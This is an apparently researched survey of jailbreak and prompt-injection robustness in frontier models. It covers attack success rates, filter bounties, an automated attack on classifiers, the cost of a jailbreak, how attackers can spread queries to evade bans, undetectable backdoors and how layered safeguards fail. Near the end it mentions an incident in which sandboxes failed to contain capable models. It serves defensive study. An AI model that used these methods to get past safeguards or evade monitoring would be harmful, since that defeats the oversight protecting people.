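A standard static attack scored 0% against all six models, although the researchers used a different set of tasks for the GPT-5.6 models. The attacker also failed completely when it trained against Luna or Terra from the start. Adversarial training or other safety work had evidently made these models much harder to attack, but an attacker that trained on easier targets first could still find many failures.

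Some of those failures also persisted after an update. The researchers trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 until it succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of cases. Meta reported that the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, resisted prompt injection better. The same attacker, with no further training, still succeeded against it in 73.9% of cases.

### Do more capable models resist better?

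If these failures are mistakes, a more capable model might make fewer of them. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' robustness in a public attack contest with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models tended to be somewhat more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

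Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to targeted work, such as separate filters and extra training. Developers now do this work on a large scale. OpenAI, for example, used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks while testing GPT-5.6's safeguards.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar result from another public contest, in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants broke every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its capability did.

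Greater capability could make models more robust even if the two correlate only weakly across companies, because companies differ greatly in how much they invest in safeguards, and this could hide the effect. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concludes that size does not significantly predict robustness, but it tested only seven models, and its correlation of −0.64 is large enough to matter if it isn't due to chance.

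Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer link between capability and resistance than appears in Davies's data. Part of the difference may be that Panfilov's attackers were models following fixed instructions, while Davies's were people free to invent new methods.

### Comparing models that differ mainly in size

Howe and colleagues avoided the differences between companies by comparing models within the same family. Their Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights, and they also tested models from the Qwen2.5 family. Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. When the models classified film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made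 no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that larger size helped more consistently with a narrower problem, in which an attacker puts wrongly labelled examples in a model's prompt. Larger models tended to tolerate more of these examples, but only among models that could learn the task from correct ones.

Model size improved robustness more reliably once Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example took more to process. The researchers then measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. At every model size, the computation the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's. If, for example, it grew with the square root of the defender's, quadrupling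 the training computation would only double the computation needed for the attack.

Attacking became harder relative to defending as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more resources than defending it. No model in the study had reached that point, and the largest were far smaller than today's leading models. The study also covered mostly classifiers, and its strongest attack used the target's gradients, so the trend could be different for a chatbot whose attackers see only its replies.

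### Giving a model more time to reason

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini without training them on the attacks. When the task had a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem with misleading text inserted, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions.

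Longer reasoning did not help much with requests for harmful information. An attacking model could usually reword a request so that the answer didn't clearly break OpenAI's rules but was still relevant to the harmful goal. In such cases, the target may not have made a mistake. Better reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't determine what the rule should be when the same information has both harmless and harmful uses.

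The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they were facing. The team then tried the successful attacks from each level on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
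| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the number of attempts people needed, but they still succeeded. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes get a model to reason less, which removed some of the protection, although a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

Later studies found that the benefit depends on further conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that extra reasoning also protects smaller open models when attackers cannot see it, but consistently makes them less robust when attackers can. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, so it may be a poor substitute for adversarial training.

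Two studies from early 2026 found that models resisted particular attacks much better at higher reasoning effort. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a long text. The open model gpt-oss-20b responded safely 7% of the time with low reasoning effort, 60% with medium and 76% with high. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack had a success rate of 14% against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 23% with low, but 0% with medium.

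*Climbing the Hill* trained an attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of cases, even though the model was also using medium reasoning effort. As with the twelve defences, blocking one attack completely did not guarantee protection against an attacker that had adapted to the target.

### Whether the failures will fade

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful goals, and found that disguising a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working. But adaptive attacks still broke all three models, and newer versions were not always more robust. Davies recalls that some people expected models to become clever enough to recognise harmful requests however an attacker presented them. The decline of fixed disguises offers some support for this view,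 but it may owe more to training against familiar disguises than to greater understanding.

The opposing view is that attackers gain from the same progress. OpenAI built GPT-Red, its strongest attacker, from GPT-5.5, its most capable model at the time. Davies says that whenever defenders improved, the institute's own attackers developed more sophisticated methods. The 4-billion-weight model's success against Terra shows that an attacker does not have to match its target's general ability.

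Attacking the best-defended models takes far more effort than it used to, and training an attacker directly against them can fail completely. The evidence fits the view that greater capability makes a model easier to defend but does not protect it automatically. A more capable model can learn more from each adversarial example and apply a clear rule more consistently, but its developer still has to supply the examples and the rule. Neither adversarial training nor longer reasoning has yet removed the failures from a general-purpose model.

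Greater capability can also make the remaining failures more serious. Complicated jailbreaks often make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done, which gives some protection even when the safeguards fail. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort.

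## The cost of breaking deployed safeguards and the chance of being detected

Many of the tests described so far let the attacker try as often as they liked. Someone who wants to misuse a leading model usually has to reach it through a company's website or programming interface, where several safeguards work together:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests.
- Filters read the user's request, the model's reply or both, and block whatever they judge harmful.
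- Account enforcement means that the company looks for users who seem to be attacking the system and bans them.

A jailbreak has to get past the model's refusal training and the filters in the same exchange, and the attacker has to find it before losing the account. If refusal training and a filter each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. Real attackers succeed more often because they look for inputs that beat both.

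The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a model's own refusals are much easier to get past than the strongest filters. Those filters cover only a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so requests about other subjects often face weaker protection.

### Anthropic's filters

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, describing what the filters should allow and block. The constitution allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude used the constitution to generate many example requests and replies, some translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the filters on them. One filter reads the user's request and another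 reads the reply as the model writes it. The research paper of the same name (2025) adds that the request filter can also catch attempts to get around the reply filter.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A revised version refused only an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

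In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these filters. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. In one week, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 3,700 hours. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants had done so by the end, but only one of them had found a clearly universal jailbreak.

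The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow an answer's instructions to find out if they work. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who kept triggering the filters and fix the weaknesses those people found.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version. The earlier reply filter checked replies without the user's request, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in context. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that checks the request and reply together, which was more robust but cost 50% more to run. They then cut the cost by adding a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the protected model already computes while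 writing its reply. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of real traffic, to a larger classifier. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the combination caught more attacks.

The table shows what paid testers found against four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak is one that did this for all eight.

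| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Running cost (earlier filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. During a month of trials on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. The fall in cost and in wrongly blocked requests is clearer than the gain in robustness. If the final version had been no better than the earlier filters, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

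The zeros in the table also depend on who searched for jailbreaks. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Attacks that get past filters vary in how much they weaken the model. Two that worked against the earlier filters cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The large difference suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

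### An automated attack on two filters

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an automated decision-only attack, which relies only on whether each input is blocked, and tested it on two leading filters. The attack cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and cost about $210 and used about 800,000 queries on OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The jailbreaks it found also worked on questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had achieved this without building on attacks written by people.

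The queries cost only a small fraction of a cent each, but an outsider could not have repeated the attack for a few hundred dollars:

- The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. It says that on ordinary accounts, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban.
- The automated search attacked only the filters. The institute used a jailbreak found by a person to get past the underlying model's refusals.
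- Developing the attack took months. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

The institute told both companies before publishing and withheld some details, and both have since developed countermeasures. However, the work of developing an attack is largely one-off. If someone released working software for a comparable attack, later attackers would avoid most of the labour but would still have to send the queries. The institute therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns of attack across many requests.

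### Pricing a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to break a model together with its filters. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester, on four leading models. The test set contained 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of these areas.

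| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, 1,000 random attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work. They used that limit to estimate that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least about $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

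The same figure appears wherever the search found nothing, including for biological threats on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure depends on how much FAR.AI searched, and a larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher one, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong. It applies only to this kind of search, and someone with a better method might spend less.

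The $58 and $278 figures for the two weaker models are FAR.AI's total spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the jailbreaks were variants of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first jailbreak in a particular area and confirming that it works reliably. Excluding biological threats, they estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

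The two methods even differ on which area is Grok's weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price of breaking its safeguards against cyber threats at $24, the lowest of any area, while the other estimate puts it at $206, the highest of the four. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They cover the queries but not the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. The success counts are probably a little low, because the automated judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. But nobody tested whether the models' answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

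FAR.AI stresses that an attacker stopped by one company can try another company's model. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker needs to break only the easiest one. A ban from one service does not protect the others unless the companies share information about attackers.

A model with no known universal jailbreak can still give forbidden help with particular requests. Wilson (2026) reports in *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* that people got around some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about a week of their release in June 2026. The White House responded with an export control directive on both models, citing national security. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted the directive as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Narrow jailbreaks are less useful to someone who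 needs help with every stage of a long project, but one answer may be enough for someone stuck on a single step.

### Attacks that respond to the model

FAR.AI used only static attacks, because adaptive searches for so many requests would have cost too much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that adaptive attacks still broke three Claude models. It used an open model as the attacker. In the adaptive search, the attacker wrote several versions of a request, read the target's replies, and developed the most promising versions further. In another test, the attacker reworded the request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models judged the answer harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

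| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both of the above, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

FAR.AI had also tested Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible, because an attack that works on 8.52% of requests falls far short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold. The requests also differed. This study covered ten broad categories, including fraud, hate speech and medical advice, and the strongest filters do not cover many of these. It also did not model the filters and monitoring of a full commercial service, which would lower the success rates further.

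Fable 5's low rates partly reflect how often it gave no answer. It replied to 56.1% of the attempts in the pooled row, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Often declining to answer does protect against misuse, but it may also make a model less useful to honest users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

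The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, which may have been better at persuasion. They consider the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

The successful searches were usually short. Against Fable 5.1, more than half of the adaptive search's successes came at the first of three steps. A search this short leaves few blocked requests for a company to notice, unlike one that makes hundreds of thousands of queries.

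### Hours of expert work

Skilled labour can cost an attacker much more than queries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and an already public attack for one model, but more than seven hours and a new attack of their own for another released six months later. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

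The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies widely, even among recent models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the team's skill. The team also learns from each attack, so a model tested later may take less time to break even if its safeguards are no weaker.

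These figures describe models released up to late 2025. For newer ones, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, it reported rates on chemical weapons of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a rate on biological weapons of 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and some requests are much harder than others. Even so, a low rate per attempt protects a model well only if something limits the number of attempts.

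### How monitoring raises the price

Account bans can provide that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags half the queries in a search and the company bans each account after 100 flags. A search with 660,000 queries then produces 330,000 flags and uses up 3,300 accounts. If each account costs $10 to open, they cost $33,000 in total, a hundred times what the institute paid for its queries. An attacker who abandons each account after 99 flags avoids the bans but still needs 3,334 accounts.

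*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that researchers should measure attacks in this way. It gives the cost as

total queries × cost of a query + flagged queries × cost of a flag

In the example, each flag costs 10 cents, because a $10 account lasts for 100 flags, while each query costs a twentieth of a cent, so flags account for almost the whole expense. Suppose another attack needs twice as many queries but triggers the filter only 5% of the time. It would use 660 accounts and cost about $7,300 in total, compared with about $33,300 for the first attack, although it would look twice as expensive if we counted only queries.

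The 2023 paper found that existing attacks were not designed to avoid flags and triggered many of them. It recommends that researchers report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can work out the cost of attacking a particular service. A decision-only search can reduce its flags but can't avoid them entirely, since it needs some blocked inputs to locate the filter's boundary.

The idea of counting detections goes back to work on image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed examining each account's queries as a sequence, because queries that may look harmless alone can together reveal a search for an input that fools the classifier. The account is cancelled as soon as an attack appears to be in progress. The paper measures an attacker's cost by the number of detections before the attack succeeds, because each one means opening another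 account. How much this deters attackers depends on what an account requires, such as a fee, a phone number or a valid credit card.

Bans work poorly if the company treats every account separately. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, points out that a persistent attacker can switch to a new account or internet address and continue the search from the last query. Blacklight therefore rejects every query it detects as part of an attack, whichever account sent it. This slows the attacker only if the system detects most of the queries, since the attacker can still learn from those that get through.

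An attacker can also spread queries over a longer period. If flags expire after a month, an attacker could replace the 3,334 accounts in the example with 500 accounts used for about seven months. During that time, the defender may change the filters and make the attacker's progress useless. A company that compares traffic across accounts may also notice hundreds of them sending similar text.

Monitoring provides much less protection against attacks that need few queries. *Stateful Detection* acknowledges that its method cannot detect an attack prepared entirely offline, such as one made on a substitute model. A jailbreak that works on the first or second attempt, as many did against Fable 5.1, may also succeed before any pattern appears. Once a universal jailbreak has been shared, other people can use it without repeating the search, so their attacks may not show a pattern either.

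### False bans

A company can raise an attacker's costs by banning accounts sooner. With a limit of 10 flags per account, the search in the example would use up 33,000 accounts. But honest users trigger filters too. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, an average user would collect 10 flags after about 20,000 queries. A scientist whose work resembles the forbidden subjects might trigger the filter on 2% of queries and reach the limit after about 500. The probe in Anthropic's system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did.

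Attackers are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and its monitoring catches 90% of the attackers while wrongly flagging one honest user in 10,000. If the company banned every flagged user, it would ban 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest people. It could have staff review each case, or limit accounts instead of closing them, but both options give attackers more time.

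A wrongly closed account may leave someone without access to their work, which is more serious than the inconvenience of a wrongly blocked query. The *Blacklight* paper gives this as one reason companies may hesitate to use automatic bans. Bans could also affect people who look for jailbreaks in order to report them, because their queries look like an attacker's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers already lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find.

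### Open weights

None of this monitoring is possible when an attacker runs a model on their own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and query the model without the developer seeing, so the developer has no record of failed attempts and no account to ban.

An attacker with a copy of an open model can remove its trained refusals and, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, also switch off any separate filters. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot fix the copies people already have. The institute's experts broke open models about as quickly as they broke the most weakly defended closed ones, and *State of Jailbreaks* estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to break than well-defended closed systems.

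A protection that lasts after release would have to be part of the weights. The institute cites early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is not yet clear how precisely or how well this works.

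## What a failed search proves and how far safeguards can be relied on

One working attack proves that a system can fail, but a failed search shows only that a particular searcher, with a particular method and budget, did not find an attack that works. In July 2026, for example, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. Less than a week after FAR.AI published that result, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that someone had found one, which got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's result covered only the attacks it ran, and FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the result was "not a certificate of safety".

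### What random tests establish

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 inputs at random from ordinary use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model fails on a share p of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^10,000

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than that. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that answers 10 million queries a day would still fail 3,000 times a day.

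We can infer very little from the limit about inputs an optimiser chooses. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful message in a billion. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a message, but a search guided by the filter's outputs might find one within a few thousand queries.

Developers can learn more by sampling attackers instead of inputs. None of the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's prototype filters found a universal jailbreak. If future attackers were like them and made a similar effort, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% would succeed. But 1.6% of a thousand attackers is 16 people, and one of them could share the jailbreak with everyone else. The participants also averaged only about 16 hours of work, and a determined attacker might spend months.

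Passing a test is weaker evidence if earlier versions of the system failed it and the developer kept adjusting the training and trying again. In a 2023 agenda, Gleave expected companies to do this. If each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 flawed versions passes. Anyone who sees only the final result will overestimate how much it proves.

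### Failures that tests rarely trigger

A developer also learns little from random tests if real use differs from them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave safely unless they meet a trigger condition that is rare in testing but common in use. Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. In one example, a self-driving car's test data includes very little snow, but a customer in a snowy region drives through it on nearly every trip.

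Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet the condition and δ the share of real inputs that do. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester runs m random tests and tries to estimate how much harm the model will do in use. The model may be safe, or it may be an unsafe one that behaves identically except when triggered. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test triggers the unsafe model, and the results are the same for both. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for at least one of the two models will be at least

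(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

For example, if the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but half of real inputs, and L is 1, the average error after 1,000 tests is still at least 0.11. More tests would help. If the trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 test inputs, the tester needs 1,000 tests on average to see it once, and 2,996 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But a tester who doesn't know about the trigger can't know how rare it is.

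A tester can also choose each input based on the previous answers, as an outside optimiser does. Srivastava shows that this doesn't always help by selecting the trigger inputs with a hash function, which in effect assigns a random number to every input. Inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Earlier answers then give no clue about where the triggers are, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. The image attacks worked because similar pictures received similar scores, but the hash function leaves no such pattern to follow.

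An attacker would face the same difficulty. These triggers are also, on average, no more common in real use than in tests, so Srivastava's lower bound on the error, (εL/4)(1 − mε), is small. If ε is 0.1%, L is 1 and the tester makes 100 queries (m = 100), the bound is about 0.0002. A failure can escape an adaptive tester but occur often in use only if someone has information that the tester lacks.

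Srivastava therefore considers a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. The model receives two strings, x and π, and misbehaves when the function turns π into x. Someone with the key can work out the right π for any x and so trigger the model every time, but a tester who can only send queries has to guess. If each string has 128 bits, making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have given about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. A tester who can compute the function doesn't need to guess, because they can pick any π and calculate the matching x. A tester with the model's weights might be able to extract the function from them.

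Srivastava constructed these worst cases, and they don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. The proofs also assume that the unsafe model behaves perfectly normally whenever the trigger is absent, but a real model might show signs of the problem even then. Srivastava's extension to less clear-cut triggers contains an error, since its formula for adaptive testers gives zero in a case where it should match the main result.

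Srivastava suggests that testers examine a model's internals with a probe that detects the trigger condition. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the condition is present. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples from testing and another 62,000 from real use are enough to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But someone who could measure the harm directly in real-use samples would need only about 740 of them for the same accuracy. This comparison supports monitoring models after release more than it supports using probes.

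### Backdoors that querying cannot reveal

The person with the secret key could be whoever trained the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well in the bank's tests but contains a backdoor, a hidden way to control its answers. The company secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last few digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

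Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any model using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. If an input contains a valid signature, the altered model gives the answer that the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no program can do in a practical amount of time. Even someone who has seen many inputs with valid signatures cannot produce a new one. Training an attacker or allowing it more queries would therefore not help it find the backdoor.

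This guarantee covers only testers who query the model. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from testers who can read all the weights and training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. To detect the tampering, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. One of the two types is a neural network with a single hidden layer, which is far simpler than a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to other popular kinds of training.

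The result also limits how far anyone can certify that a finished model is robust. If a trainer appears to use a method that produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, but plants an undetectable backdoor, the resulting classifier has an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. An inspector would therefore need evidence about how the trainer produced the model.

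Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to disable a backdoor without finding it, and each has problems:

- The customer can demand proof that the trainer ran the training correctly, with properly random numbers. This requires much more computation, and it doesn't work well if the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.
- The customer can train the model a little further. The signature backdoors can survive this.
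- The customer can add random noise to every input. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor uses, and too much noise makes the model useless.

An attacker who doesn't control the training has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attack works only if the model learns the secret trigger rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

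Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko points out that having the model's weights doesn't by itself provide them, so the result doesn't help a tester who has never seen the backdoor in action.

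If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, some failures exist that no practical search with limited access can find. They are exceptions to the claim that an outsider can exploit any system by default, because only someone with the key can use them. There is no evidence that ordinary training creates them by accident. But customers are still at risk, because whoever trained a model could exploit it even if it passed every test based on queries.

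### How much layers add

Because every safeguard misses something, developers combine several. If three safeguards each let through 1 in 100 harmful attempts, and their mistakes are independent, about one attempt in a million gets past all three. An attacker who guesses blindly would then need about a million attempts on average.

Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt and can solve each layer separately. After about 100 attempts, the attacker finds a change that gets past the first layer, keeps it, and varies something else until an attempt gets past the second, which takes about 100 more. The third layer takes about another 100, so the whole search takes about 300 attempts instead of a million.

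This shortcut works only if the solutions don't interfere with one another. A change that gets an input past one layer might make the next layer more likely to flag it, or might spoil the model's answer. The table shows how the average number of attempts depends on what the attacker can do and on whether the layers share a weakness.

| Situation | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent layers, blind attacker | 1,000,000 |
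| Attacker solves one layer separately, then must beat the other two together | 10,100 |
| Attacker solves all three layers separately | 300 |
| Blind attacker, but half of each layer's mistakes come from a weakness that all three share | 200 |

The UK AI Security Institute attacked the filters and the models' own refusals separately. A company can make this harder by giving the same response whether a filter or the model refuses, although honest users then won't learn why the system blocked them. Hiding which layer refused doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a copy of one layer, for example because the company built it from an open model.

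The last row of the table is the most worrying, since the attacker needs no information. If 1 attempt in 200 exploits a weakness that every layer shares, that attempt gets through no matter how many layers there are. Layers may share weaknesses because developers trained them on the same examples or built them from the same model. The 2023 agenda warns against simply trusting the combined verdict of several models, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others, and an attacker can combine tricks aimed at different models.

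*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) recommends testing safeguards separately as well as together. If a model's refusals and an external filter miss the same requests, having both may add nothing. Suppose each lets through 1% of attacks on its own. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would let through 0.01%. If the pair instead lets through 0.8%, the second safeguard adds very little, and testing only the whole system wouldn't reveal this.

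Wang, Knight and colleagues also argue that tests of closed models should assume a limited number of queries, because companies can ban accounts. Bans add more protection when the other safeguards force an attacker to make many attempts. If a company closes each account after 50 refusals, an attacker who needs a million attempts will use up about 20,000 accounts, while one who needs 300 will use up about six.

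OpenAI's recent experience illustrates the risk of relying on one layer of protection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

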